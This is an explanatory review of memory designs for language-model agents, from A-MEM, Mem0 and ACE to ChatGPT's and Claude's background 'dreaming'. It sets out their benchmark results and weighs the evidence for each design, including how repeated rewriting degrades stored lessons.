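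Zhang and colleagues compared AdaMEM-Low with earlier systems using small open models. The WebShop score, from 0 to 100, measures how closely the purchase matches the request.

| | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop score | Tokens per ALFWorld task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 45.2% | 46.8% | 71.4 | 77,000 |
| ReasoningBank | 49.3% | 51.2% | 68.6 | 81,000 |
| Synapse | 52.1% | 52.2% | 65.4 | 117,000 |
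| AdaMEM-Low | 54.0% | 58.2% | 74.2 | 90,000 |

On WebShop, the two older systems did worse than no memory. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the timing of retrieval, since it is hard to tell from the shop's home page which past experience will be relevant. On HotpotQA, the four results were within 1.4 points of one another.

The comparison doesn't show ReasoningBank at its best. To give every system the same material, the researchers built all the memories in advance from successful trajectories, so their version of ReasoningBank had no lessons from failures and added no memories during the test. It also gained 9.5 points on ALFWorld when it could retrieve more experiences, whereas in Ouyang and colleagues' test each additional experience lowered performance. The best number to retrieve seems to depend on the model and the tasks.

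A further experiment separates the value of the stored experience from the value of writing advice. Here the agent received new help at every step, in familiar ALFWorld rooms:

| What the agent received | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| A strategy based on retrieved experience | 65.5% |
| The retrieved experience itself | 59.3% |
| A strategy written without any experience | 34.8% |
| Nothing | 45.2% |

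So distilling raw experience into advice helped, but advice with no experience behind it was worse than no advice. In one failed attempt, the agent repeatedly tried to "move" a knife to a side table before going to the table. It concluded that "move" was the wrong verb and advised itself to "put" the knife on the table, a command the simulation doesn't accept. The agent was at the table by then, so "move" would have worked.

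Wrong conclusions like these are one reason Zhang and colleagues leave failures out of the memory. They argue that agents tend to over-generalise from failures. This doesn't really contradict Ouyang and colleagues, who use a judge and a separate prompt for failures. That method may produce better lessons than an agent draws in the middle of a task.

AdaMEM-Low also relies on the agent to notice that its strategy isn't working. An agent looking for a butter knife searched 17 cabinets and 7 drawers, decided the search was merely incomplete, and continued until it ran out of steps.

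To improve the advice, the researchers trained the model further on strategies from successful attempts, keeping only those that changed the agent's next action. This filter removes advice that merely accompanied a success. On WebShop, training on strategies from all successful attempts lowered the score from 76.1 to 73.9, while adding the filter raised it by 1.3 points. The same training helped on ALFWorld, but the paper gives two different results for it, 59.8% and 65.5%.

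### REM: one document per repair

Coding agents produce especially long trajectories. In the collection that Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026) used for *REM* (Reusable Experience Memory), a single bug fix took 55,000 to 170,000 tokens, most of them spent on paths the agent later abandoned. REM turns each trajectory into a four-part document of about 270 tokens that records where the problem was, what caused it, how the agent fixed it and how it checked the fix.

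In the library upgrade described earlier, replacing a missing function broke something else. The document for that task might list the affected files, identify the removed function as the cause, describe the adapter that solved the problem, and list the tests that confirmed it. ReasoningBank's entries leave out such details so that they apply more widely, but REM keeps them because the next bug may well be in the same code.

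When a new bug report arrives, the program finds the five documents with the most similar embeddings, and a model chooses one of them. The agent reads it before doing anything else. REM also stores an implementation record, which contains up to 12,000 characters of the edits and checks from the old trajectory. The agent sees this record only if one of its own checks fails, and only for one turn. The program then removes the record so that the old solution doesn't keep influencing the new one.

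The test used 99 bugs and 300 solved trajectories, with labels showing which trajectory was related to which bug. The researchers could therefore give the agent the right trajectory in various forms and separate the effect of an entry's form from the quality of retrieval. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Costs are in tokens, weighted by price.

| What the agent received | Bugs fixed | Cost per task |
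|---|---|---|
| No memory | 24.9% | 452,000 |
| The right trajectory, raw | 24.2% | 768,000 |
| The right trajectory, as a summary | 23.2% | 378,000 |
| The right trajectory, as a four-part document | 26.3% | 463,000 |
| REM, document only | 26.9% | 374,000 |
| REM, document and record | 27.6% | 374,000 |

The figures for no memory and for the two versions of REM are averages of three runs, and the rest are from single runs. REM fixed more bugs than the agent without memory in all three runs, but the 2.7-point difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.22). Most of that difference comes from the document alone. When the record stayed in the context window after its one turn, the result dropped back to 24.9%.

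The 17% cost saving is clearer, though it isn't specific to REM's format, since an ordinary summary of the right trajectory saved almost as much. REM had its largest advantage in finding the right trajectory. Its first choice was correct for 68.7% of the bugs, compared with 55.6% for LangMem, the best of four existing memory systems.

Chen and colleagues also measured how much of the material the agents used. They counted the names of files, functions and other parts of the code in each text and checked how many the agent later mentioned. Agents mentioned 27% of the names in the raw trajectory, 46% of those in the summary and 69% of those in REM's document. Mentioning a name doesn't prove that it helped, but agents seem to ignore most of a long transcript even when it is the right one.

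The test was favourable to REM in one respect, because the related trajectory for every bug came from the same software project and the collection didn't change. Chen and colleagues didn't test what happens when the code changes and an old document describes files or functions that no longer exist.

They also tested other models, with one run per condition. The document helped the weaker ones a little. Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed 24 bugs instead of 20, and Opus 4.6 fixed 32 instead of 31. The two strongest models did worse with it. Sonnet 5 fell from 52 to 50, and Opus 4.8 from 47 to 39. Giving these two models a document about the correct trajectory didn't remove the loss, so bad retrieval can't fully explain it. The researchers think that a strong agent would have found the fault without help and that the account of an earlier repair interferes with its reasoning. They recommend trying each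 new model without memory first.

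## A-MEM and Agentic Context Engineering: how new entries change old ones

Thought-Retriever and ReasoningBank only add entries, while A-MEM and Agentic Context Engineering (ACE) also use new material to change existing ones. A-MEM rewrites the descriptions of older notes when a related note is added. ACE keeps lessons in an itemised list and changes them one at a time.

### What an A-MEM note contains

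Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *A-Mem*, took their design from the Zettelkasten ("slip box"), a method of note-taking in which each card holds one idea and refers to other cards. In A-MEM, each message or event becomes a note with seven parts:

m = {c, t, K, G, X, e, L}

Each note stores the original text (c) and its time (t). A language model distills both into keywords (K), a few broad tags (G) and a one-sentence description of the context (X). The program then computes a single embedding (e) from the text, keywords, tags and description. The note also holds a list of links to other notes (L).

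A new note goes through four steps:

1. The model writes the keywords, tags and description, and the program computes the embedding.
2. The program compares the new note with all the stored ones by cosine similarity and picks the k nearest.
3. The model reads these neighbours and decides which of them to link to the new note.
4. For each neighbour, the model decides whether the new note changes how the old one should be described. If so, it rewrites the old note's description, keywords and tags. The original text and time stay as they were.

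The released code combines the last two steps, according to *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), so each new note requires two model calls. When a question arrives, the program retrieves the notes whose embeddings are most similar to the question's, along with notes linked to them.

### Three notes about a half marathon

Suppose a user mentions three things to an assistant over the course of a month.

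| Date | What she said | First description | Description after the third note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | "I'm up at five most days now, out running before work." | The user has a new morning routine. | The user is training for a half marathon before work. |
| 20 March | "Don't put anything in my diary for 12 April." | The user is unavailable on 12 April. | The user is keeping 12 April free for a half marathon. |
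| 2 April | "My number for the half marathon came today. It's on the 12th." | The user has a place in a half marathon on 12 April. | (unchanged) |

When the second note arrives, the model does not link it to the first. The third note shares the topic of running with one and a date with the other, so the model links it to both and rewrites their descriptions.

If she later asks how long she has been training, the first note will be a good match, although she never mentioned training in it. This assumes that the program recomputes the note's embedding after the rewrite, since the old one reflects the old description.

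Both new descriptions are guesses. She may run at five because the baby wakes her at half past four, and she may have kept 12 April free for her mother's birthday before she got a place in the race. The notes still contain the original sentences, so a model that reads them carefully can see that she gave no reason. But if she mentions a sore knee next week, the model may treat the training as fact and describe the knee as a running injury.

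### A-MEM's original results

Xu and colleagues tested A-MEM mainly on LoCoMo, whose conversations between two people run to as many as 35 sessions. The score is an F1 for words shared with a reference answer, from 0 to 100. One baseline gave the model the whole conversation. The researchers also ran A-MEM without its rewriting step, and then without links as well. These are the results with GPT-4o-mini:

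| Question type, as printed | Whole conversation | Notes only | Notes and links | Full A-MEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 25.0 | 9.7 | 21.4 | 27.0 |
| Multi-hop | 18.4 | 24.6 | 31.2 | 45.9 |
| Temporal | 12.0 | 7.8 | 10.1 | 12.1 |
| Open-domain | 40.4 | 13.3 | 39.2 | 44.7 |
| Adversarial | 69.2 | 15.3 | 44.2 | 50.0 |

A-MEM used about 2,500 tokens per question, compared with 16,900 for the whole conversation. It scored higher on everything except the adversarial questions, which the model should decline because the conversation doesn't contain the answer.

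A-MEM's only large gain over a model given the whole conversation is in the row labeled multi-hop, the category for questions that require facts from several sessions. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that linked notes help with complex reasoning, but the row is probably mislabeled. LoCoMo numbers its categories in the order multi-hop, temporal, open-domain, single-hop, adversarial. If the rows follow that order, the large gain came on questions about when things happened, which would make sense for a system that dates every note. The real multi-hop scores would then be in the first row, where A-MEM led by only two points.

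Rewriting old notes raised the score in every category, by 2 to 15 points. This is the best evidence for that step, although nobody checked whether the new descriptions were true. Links seem to have helped even more in four of the five categories, but the version with only notes scored suspiciously low. That version is essentially naive RAG with extra labels, and it shouldn't need links to find a fact stated once. The original baselines didn't include naive RAG; *Memory Tax* made that comparison in 2026.

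The researchers also chose k separately for each type of question (40 or 50 with the GPT models), which in practice would require knowing the type in advance. GPT-4o, a stronger model, scored 13 points higher in the open-domain row and 16 points higher on adversarial questions when given the whole conversation than when using A-MEM. A-MEM did best in every category with four small open models, which made poor use of the full text.

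### Mem0: add, update, delete or leave alone

A-MEM never changes what someone said, whereas *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that keeps only extracted facts and lets the model change or remove them. After each exchange, a model picks out facts worth keeping, using a summary of the conversation and the ten previous messages as context. For each fact, the program finds the ten most similar memories, and the model chooses one of four operations. ADD stores the fact as a new memory, UPDATE adds detail to an old one, DELETE removes a memory that the fact contradicts, and NOOP changes nothing. Given the new staff handbook from the Thought-Retriever example, Mem0 could delete the old holiday allowance and store the new one. But a mistaken deletion is hard to reverse. If a user says she is off cheese until Easter and the model deletes the memory that she loves it,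 Mem0 will no longer have that memory at Easter. A second version of Mem0 stores facts as a graph and marks contradicted relationships as invalid, so it can still answer questions about the past.

### Dynamic Cheatsheet: rewriting everything

Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, went further and had the model write out the entire memory again after every question. The memory is a single text of strategies, worked solutions and pieces of code. A generator answers the question with this cheatsheet in its context window. A curator, which is the same model with different instructions, then reads the old cheatsheet M, the question x and the answer y, and writes the next version:

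Mᵢ₊₁ = Cur(Mᵢ, xᵢ, yᵢ)

The curator isn't given the correct answer, so it has to judge whether a solution is worth keeping. A second version of the system finds the three most similar earlier questions, and then the curator updates the cheatsheet before the generator answers.

The method works very well when one technique solves every problem. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24, as in 8 × (7 + 7 − 11). GPT-4o solved 10 of 100 puzzles with a basic prompt, 19 with the system's instructions and an empty cheatsheet, and 99 with the second version. GPT-4o had written a short Python program that tries every combination, and the program stayed in the cheatsheet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept doing the arithmetic without code and improved only from 12 to 14.

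The gains on varied problems were smaller. On 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 7 with the basic prompt, 11 with the instructions and an empty cheatsheet, and 15 with the first version of the full system. So half of the improvement came from the instructions. GPT-4o solved 11 with either an empty cheatsheet or the first version.

Suzgun and colleagues noticed that models are better at reading long texts than at writing them. The curator sometimes wrote a remark such as "Previous content [...] preserved" instead of copying out the old cheatsheet. The program keeps only the latest version, so the content that the remark replaced was lost.

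*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a more dramatic case from running Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as email, music and payments that an agent operates by writing code. After 60 steps, the cheatsheet held 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the curator cut the cheatsheet to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no memory. The paper calls this "context collapse". It describes only this one case and doesn't report how often collapse happens.

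### ACE: editing one item at a time

ACE stores its lessons as a playbook, a list of separate items. Each item has an identification number, a short text, and two counters for how often it helped and how often it did harm. Three roles share the work, and in the main tests one model played all of them:

- The generator attempts a task with the playbook in its context window and marks which items were useful or misleading.
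- The reflector reads the trajectory and works out what went right or wrong, in up to five rounds.
- The curator turns these lessons into a few new items.

Ordinary code then adds the new items to the playbook and updates the counters. It also compares items by their embeddings and removes near-duplicates, either after each update or only when the playbook gets too long. The model never has to copy out the old items, so it can't drop them by accident.

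Suppose a user asks an agent to split the electricity bill with her flatmates. The agent guesses who they are from past payments and sends a request to her brother. The reflector notes that the agent never opened the phone's contacts, which list her flatmates. The curator writes an item: "Find flatmates in the phone's contacts, not in the payment history." The rest of the playbook stays unchanged. If the item helps with the next bill, the generator marks it as helpful, and the item's counter goes up by one.

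These counters resemble the importance counts in ExpeL, except that the marks come from the model that has just used the item. Both record a model's opinion of an item, not the item's measured effect on success.

### ACE's results

Each AppWorld score below is the average of four percentages: the share of single tasks completed and the share of scenarios (groups of related tasks) completed in full, each on a normal and a harder set. The model was DeepSeek-V3.1. GEPA is a method that tries many versions of a prompt and keeps the best.

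| | AppWorld average |
|---|---|
| No memory | 42.4% |
| GEPA, after practice on training tasks | 46.4% |
| ACE, after practice with correct answers | 59.4% |
| ACE, after practice without correct answers | 57.2% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, learning during the test | 51.9% |
| ACE, learning during the test | 56.1% |
| ACE, learning during the test after practice | 59.5% |

In Zhang, Hu and colleagues' main results, ACE scored 59.5%, 7.6 points more than Dynamic Cheatsheet's 51.9%. Another table in the paper shows that this ACE agent had first practised on training tasks, which Dynamic Cheatsheet doesn't appear to have done. Without that practice, ACE led by 4.2 points.

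A separate experiment compared ACE with and without local edits on the normal AppWorld tasks. The average score was 53.3% with no memory, 56.9% when ACE rewrote the whole playbook, and 70.3% when it edited item by item. The reflector and the repeated practice therefore achieved little while the model kept rewriting the whole playbook.

ACE also needs good feedback. In AppWorld, the agent's code either runs or produces an error, so withholding the correct answers lowered the score by only about two points. FiNER, where the model labels figures in company filings with one of 139 types, provides no such signal. DeepSeek got 70.7% right on its own. Learning during the test, ACE scored 76.7% with the correct answers and 67.3% without them, so without them the playbook made the model worse. Occasional bad advice did less harm. When the researchers told the reflector to give harmful advice at every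 fifth step of practice, accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 76.1%. Accuracy fell below that of the model alone only when the advice was harmful at every step.

Local edits make learning much cheaper and faster, because the model writes a few lines instead of a whole document. On FiNER, ACE cost $2.90 and took an hour and a half, while Dynamic Cheatsheet cost $17.70 and took 18 hours. Practice on AppWorld used 39 million input tokens with ACE and 204 million with GEPA.

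### A few entries or the whole playbook

The playbook costs more to use than the cost of building it might suggest. ACE puts every item into the context window at every step, which more than doubled the agent's input on AppWorld, from about 172,000 tokens per task to 366,000. Providers charge less for text that a model has recently processed. With GPT-5.1, this discount applied to 92% of ACE's input and made its input bill 83% lower than it would have been at full price. An agent with no playbook would get a discount too, so the 83% doesn't show how much the playbook adds to the bill.

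In return, ACE has no retrieval step that could miss the item an agent needs. Zhang, Hu and colleagues argue that models, unlike people, do better with long, detailed instructions than with short ones, and can find the relevant parts themselves. Ouyang and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, since ReasoningBank did best with lessons from a single earlier task. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that short instructions often work better on HotpotQA and that the Game of 24 needs only one rule. On FiNER, ACE did equally well with playbook limits of 10,000 and 100,000 tokens.

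The best context length probably depends on the task. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a successor to ACE in which a model also revises the procedure for building the context. Its contexts ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens depending on the task, and training was 13.6 times as fast as with ACE. Loading everything is practical for an agent that does one kind of work, but less so for an assistant with years of notes about a person's family, diet and running, most of which are irrelevant to any one question. A-MEM suits that assistant better because it searches for a few notes instead.

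### What repeated rewriting does to a memory

A sudden fall to 122 tokens is easy to notice. Gradual loss is harder to detect, and it matters for any product that rewrites memory in the background for months. Suppose that each time a model copies out a particular detail, there is a 1% chance that it drops it. If the model rewrites the whole memory 100 times, the chance that the detail survives is:

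0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If the model edits items separately and touches this one only five times, the chance is 0.99⁵, or about 0.95.

Real losses may grow faster than this. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that errors compound, because a mistake in the memory affects what the system retrieves for the next summary. Systems that keep raw copies should be able to recover lost details. The paper also notes that LoCoMo and LongMemEval don't measure losses over many rounds, so A-MEM's LoCoMo scores don't show whether its descriptions get better or worse over time.

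Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested this with puzzles from ARC-AGI, in which the solver has to work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. They chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory, and the model wrote lessons from the correct solutions. When it processed all the solutions together, it still solved all 19. When it updated the memory after each puzzle, it solved only 10 after ten rounds. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the share it failed, but in the results that is roughly the share it solved.)

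Choosing puzzles the model had already solved exaggerates the drop, because it may have solved some of them by luck. A larger version of the experiment, with 33 puzzles and ten runs, gives a fairer estimate. GPT-5.4 solved an average of 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten rounds. The standard deviation between runs was about 5 points, so the drop after one round could be chance, but the drop after ten is too large for that.

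The researchers then restricted what the model could do when it updated the memory, using the same material in the same order:

| Permitted updates | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite old entries | 43.2% |
| Only add entries, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete entries, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Only add entries, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| None (keep the raw trajectories) | 76.6% |

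Much of the harm seems to come from a model reading its earlier conclusions while it writes new ones. In Zhang, Lin and colleagues' results, a ban on rewriting gained only 7 points as long as the model could see the old entries, and hiding them gained another 20. Rewriting is therefore probably not the most damaging step, although they call it that. ACE's curator also works with the existing playbook in view, so editing item by item probably solves only part of the problem. Deletion helped, which lends some support to Mem0's approach and to ACE's removal of duplicates.

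Entries can go wrong by losing the conditions under which they apply. In ALFWorld, some tasks require the agent to clean an object before putting it away and others don't. Lessons from one kind of task increasingly misled the agent on the other as the model kept revising them.

The decline also occurs with stronger models. In another test, a coding agent had full control of its memory for 400 steps of ARC-AGI puzzles. With GPT-5.5, it solved 78% without memory, 80% at its best with memory and 68% at the end. With Claude Sonnet 5, it solved 40% without memory, 58% at its best and 48% at the end, so memory still helped. Seven published systems, including ACE, Mem0 and Dynamic Cheatsheet, also ended below their own best score in at least one setting. Ending below a peak is limited evidence of decline, because a score that varies at random will usually do the same.

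It is more informative to compare these systems with no memory and with the raw trajectories they learned from. The figures are the percentages of tasks completed:

| | No memory | All raw trajectories | ACE | Dynamic Cheatsheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.4-mini | 52 | 59 | 52 | 52 |
| AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 66 | 74 | 64 |
| ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini | 54 | 90 | 79 | 58 |
| ALFWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79 | 92 | 73 | 81 |

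ACE beat Dynamic Cheatsheet in two of the four cases, tied in one and lost in one. It beat the raw trajectories in only one. But raw trajectories take up far more of the context window, and a store of them can't grow forever.

The researchers recommend keeping raw records and letting the model decide when to condense them. When GPT-5.4 had that choice on the ARC-AGI puzzles, it kept most of the raw examples and wrote few lessons. A-MEM already keeps the original text, so a program could rewrite all its descriptions from scratch in a single pass, the method that did no harm on the 19 puzzles. Mem0 and the first version of Dynamic Cheatsheet don't keep the original text in memory, so a model rebuilding its memory would have only its own earlier conclusions to work from.

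## ChatGPT and Claude: rewriting memory between conversations

ChatGPT and Claude also rewrite their stored entries, much of the time between conversations. A background process, which OpenAI and Anthropic both call dreaming, rereads past sessions and writes memory from them. Users don't have to wait for it, and it can use the raw history instead of the model's earlier conclusions.

### Working ahead of the question

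Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep-time Compute*, tested a simple form of this idea at Letta, a company that builds agents with memory, and the University of California, Berkeley. An agent often has most of what it needs before the user asks anything. A coding agent has the code, for example, and an assistant has the earlier conversation. Ordinarily, the model receives this context c together with the query q and reasons about both at once, using a computing budget B to produce an answer a:

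T_B(q, c) → a

With sleep-time compute, the model first receives only the context. It tries to anticipate what the user might ask and writes a new version, c′, that includes its inferences. When the query arrives, the model answers from c′ with a much smaller budget b:

S(c) → c′, then T_b(q, c′) → a

The result is text, unlike in Google's sleep framework, which stores knowledge in the model's weights.

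One of the test problems, from the AIME competition, describes a game in which Alice and Bob take turns removing either one or four counters from a stack. Alice goes first, and whoever takes the last counter wins. From this context alone, a model can work out that Bob can force a win whenever dividing the number of counters by 5 leaves a remainder of 0 or 2. The query is how many stack sizes up to 2,024 allow Bob to win, so the model only has to add the 404 sizes with remainder 0 to the 405 with remainder 2, which gives 809. If the query had been how many different ways a game with ten counters could go, the rule would not have helped.

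When the token budget was small, models that had prepared needed about a fifth as many tokens after the query to reach the same accuracy on AIME problems and school arithmetic. OpenAI's o1, however, gained little on AIME. At the largest budgets, models that did all their reasoning after the query were slightly ahead on the arithmetic problems. Lin and colleagues suspect that irrelevant inferences in c′ distracted the models that had prepared.

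The fivefold saving doesn't include the cost of preparation. Lin and colleagues found that the average cost per question, including preparation, fell by a factor of up to 2.5 when users asked ten questions about the same context. They assumed that a token generated while the user waits costs ten times as much as one generated in idle time, since fast responses are expensive to provide. Whether preparation saves money depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose a question normally takes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, and 10,000 tokens of preparation reduce this to 200. Measured in idle-time tokens, ten questions then cost 3,000 each instead of 10,000, but a single question costs 12,000. If all tokens cost the same, preparation raises the cost even for ten questions, from 1,000 each to 1,200.

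Preparation also helped more when another model judged the question more likely, given its context. In a test on software projects, where the agent had to find the files that a change would affect, preparation saved up to about a third of the tokens at small budgets, but the unprepared agent did better at large ones.

The general prompt for this background work tells the model to draw conclusions and form hypotheses and, when unsure, to replace the old fact with whatever it decides is most likely. This may be reasonable for a mathematics problem, but it is riskier for notes about a person, like the user in the A-MEM example who never said why she got up at five. Facts about a person also go out of date, which the mathematics problems never did.

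### Three versions of ChatGPT's memory

OpenAI's *Dreaming*, published on 4 June 2026, describes three versions of ChatGPT's memory:

| | What ChatGPT writes | When | What the user can see and edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved memories (April 2024) | Separate facts, mainly on request | During a conversation | The list of facts |
| First dreaming (April 2025) | Memory drawn from many chats, in addition to the saved facts | In the background | The list of saved facts, and a setting for the use of past chats |
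| New dreaming (June 2026) | Memory drawn from many chats | In the background | A summary of the memory |

Saved memories depended on strong cues, such as a user asking ChatGPT to remember a trip to Singapore in July. If the user mentioned the trip without such a cue, ChatGPT was likely to forget it. The first version of dreaming could pick up things users mentioned in passing, but it never worked well enough to replace the list of saved memories. In OpenAI's evaluations, the 2026 system works without that list.

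The change also makes ChatGPT's memory harder for users to check. The saved list was the memory itself, so users could read every entry. The new summary shows only the highlights of a memory that ChatGPT has written. Users can correct or dismiss details, add information, and tell ChatGPT which topics to bring up and when. They can also ask what else it knows about a subject. But a wrong inference that isn't in the summary is hard to find, because the user would have to think to ask about it. OpenAI doesn't explain how often the process runs, what form the entries take, or how ChatGPT chooses which ones to use in a conversation.

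### A trip that becomes a past trip

Dreaming also revises entries as time passes. In one example from OpenAI, the entry "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. In another, a user asks for take-out that is still open tonight. Working from an outdated memory, ChatGPT suggests all-night places in Singapore, where it is 5:19 on Sunday morning. With the new system, it suggests restaurants near the user's home in California.

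ChatGPT may make an update like this only because the date has passed. If the user cancelled the trip and never told ChatGPT, "You went to Singapore" would be false, while the old entry would only have been out of date. "You planned to go to Singapore in July 2026" would be safer and would still stop ChatGPT from recommending all-night noodles to someone in California.

OpenAI compared the three versions of memory on three kinds of task. The first required ChatGPT to use facts from earlier conversations. For example, when an underwater photographer asks what to buy for automatic flash control, ChatGPT gives a general shopping list if it has no memory. With memory, it names a trigger that fits the photographer's camera and housing, and warns that probably no single trigger will fully support both of the photographer's flash models. The second kind tested whether ChatGPT followed preferences,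 for instance by suggesting vegetarian meals to a vegetarian who didn't repeat the requirement. The third used questions whose correct answers depended on how much time had passed.

OpenAI reports that the new system improved on all three and calls the gain on the time-sensitive questions substantial. A gain on those questions makes sense because ChatGPT wrote the saved memories only during conversations, and they tended to go stale.

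OpenAI ran these tests on its own product, and its description doesn't mention the number of questions or whether the same language model answered with all three versions. A 2026 model might make better use of even the old saved list than a 2024 model did, so part of the gain may come from the model rather than from dreaming. OpenAI also graded ChatGPT's answers, not its memory, so the tests don't show how many stored statements were false.

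Recent changes have cut the compute needed to provide dreaming to free users to about a fifth of what it was. According to OpenAI, this made it practical to offer them the feature and to give paying users more memory. Lin and colleagues found a different saving in their tests, in the compute used to answer the question after the background work had finished.

### Claude's four layers

Anthropic announced dreaming for Claude Managed Agents, its ready-made system for running agents, on 6 May 2026, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) reported. Six months later, Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) explained how the company thinks about memory and described a series of experiments. 박 (2026), in *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)*, a Korean summary, sets out the four layers that Anthropic distinguishes:

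| Layer | What it holds | How Claude uses it later | What Claude does with it while dreaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | The raw history of each session | Searches or rereads it | Checks notes against it |
| Notes | Rules, plans and observations that seemed worth keeping | Opens the relevant files | Corrects errors and merges duplicates |
| Wiki | Linked pages, organised by topic | Follows links to what it needs | Writes, connects and prunes pages |
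| Preloaded text | A short selection of useful information | Has it in the context window from the start | Chooses what to include and keeps it short |

A dream in Managed Agents starts from an existing memory store and one to 100 past sessions, and usually takes from a few minutes to a few tens of minutes. According to the newsletter kenhuangus, which cites Anthropic's documentation, the process writes a new store and leaves the old one unchanged. A developer can therefore compare the two and discard a bad rewrite, which would have helped with the cheatsheet that collapsed to 122 tokens. Users of ChatGPT's memory summary can correct individual details, but OpenAI doesn't mention a way to compare versions.

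### What Claude writes down during a session

Claude has to write notes before it knows what will happen next. Anthropic tested how well it does this on a database task from the benchmark Continual Learning Bench. Claude queries a database to answer a series of questions. After answering each question, it learns the correct answer and can write a note. Every question begins a new session, and only the memory folder carries over.

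The scores below are average rewards, as 박 reports them:

| | Without memory | With memory | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.564 | about 0.82 | about 0.26 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.655 | 0.838 | 0.183 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0.644 | 0.833 | 0.189 |

Each row compares a model with itself, so the gain comes from the memory folder. Comparing the rows shows the effect of a stronger model. From Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, the score without memory rose by 0.091, but the score with memory rose by less than 0.02. The newer model therefore gained less from its notes, perhaps because there was less left to learn.

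The models also wrote different kinds of notes, according to 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese account of the experiments. Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of untested guesses about its mistakes. Opus 4.7 combined its notes into one document and began to mark which facts it had checked. Opus 5 usually recorded a rule, the evidence for it, the answers to earlier questions, and warnings about pitfalls. It received the correct answer after every question, which few users give an assistant. Without such feedback, ACE's playbook made its model worse on company filings.

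Anthropic also tried adding rules about what to write, one at a time. Under a rule to record only failures, Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 both lost most of the benefit of memory. Most of ReasoningBank's improvement on shopping tasks also came from successes. A database agent that writes down only its mistakes may have to work out the same correct query again.

Instructions helped an older model, Sonnet 4.6, much more. It read its memory files before fewer than half of its answers. When Anthropic told it to read them first and to test its guesses, its score almost doubled. Sonnet 5 read the files about nine times out of ten without a reminder. Anthropic now gives its strongest models only a general instruction to write a note when a user asks for one or when something is clearly worth keeping.

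### Pokémon with 413 files

In one comparison, Anthropic looked at how Sonnet 3.7 and Fable 5 played *Pokémon Red*, a long adventure game in which badges mark the player's progress. Each model had a memory folder that it could read and edit. After about 10,000 steps, Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files in 225 folders and won one badge. Fable 5 had nine files in two folders, plus a general file at the top level, and had won four badges.

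Sonnet 3.7 wrote a file for every battle, every item it picked up and every character it met. Much of this information soon went out of date, and the model spent more and more time maintaining its memory files. At one point it started a fourth set of main folders. Over the next 17 steps it created six files, deleted nine, and took no actions in the game.

Fable 5 recorded its current goal, plans for upcoming battles, routes, and rules it had worked out about the game. It left out its money and position because the screen shows both on every turn. Lorica (2026) draws on this in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* to advise storing what is hard to rediscover.

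That is sensible advice, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the progress came from better notes. Fable 5 is far more capable than Sonnet 3.7 and might have won more badges even without memory. To separate the two effects, one could give both models the same folder, or have Fable 5 play with Sonnet 3.7's 413 files. Opus 5.5 kept a similarly small set of notes and finished the game, but it too is much stronger than Sonnet 3.7.

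A short note can also be wrong. Fable 5 threw seven balls in a row at a Magikarp, one of the easiest Pokémon to catch, and failed to catch it. It then changed the timing of its button presses, caught one immediately, and wrote a rule to change the timing after three or more failures. Catching a Pokémon depends partly on luck, so one success after seven failures is weak evidence that the timing mattered.

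### Correcting a note from the transcript

Anthropic tested dreaming on a more serious mistake in the same game. To reach Cerulean City, the player has to cross Mt. Moon, a cave system with an entrance in the west and an exit in the east. A ledge near the entrance leads back to an earlier route, and the player can jump down it but not climb back up. Claude used a Pokémon Center, where players heal their Pokémon, as a landmark. The Center is near the western entrance, but Claude wrote that it was on the eastern side.

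When Claude left the Center, it therefore concluded that it had already crossed Mt. Moon and added this to its notes. A few steps later it went over the ledge. It blamed the fall on walking too far west, so it didn't correct the original error. It fell back to the earlier route three times, then retreated to a town before the mountain and never reached Cerulean City in that run.

The researchers then ran a dream on the folder containing the wrong note. Claude compared the notes with the transcripts, found the error and rewrote the note. With the corrected folder, Claude walked straight back to Mt. Moon and eventually reached Cerulean City.

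This is better evidence about memory design than the 413 files because the researchers changed the notes, but it is a single example that Anthropic chose to illustrate the benefit. Rereading can also correct a note only if the transcript contains evidence against it. In the game, Claude's observations showed where the Center was, but if a user cancels a trip without mentioning it, no transcript contains the correction.

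### Text loaded into every session

Claude can't use a note it doesn't open, so Dreaming can move important information into the text that the program loads at the start of every session. Claude then doesn't have to search for the information or know that it exists. Lorica describes poor selection in an agent tested on Continual-ARC, a benchmark of recurring puzzles. The agent had stored a rule for each puzzle, but the program automatically picked only six entries before each task. The right rule was among them on 40 of the 154 occasions when it was available.

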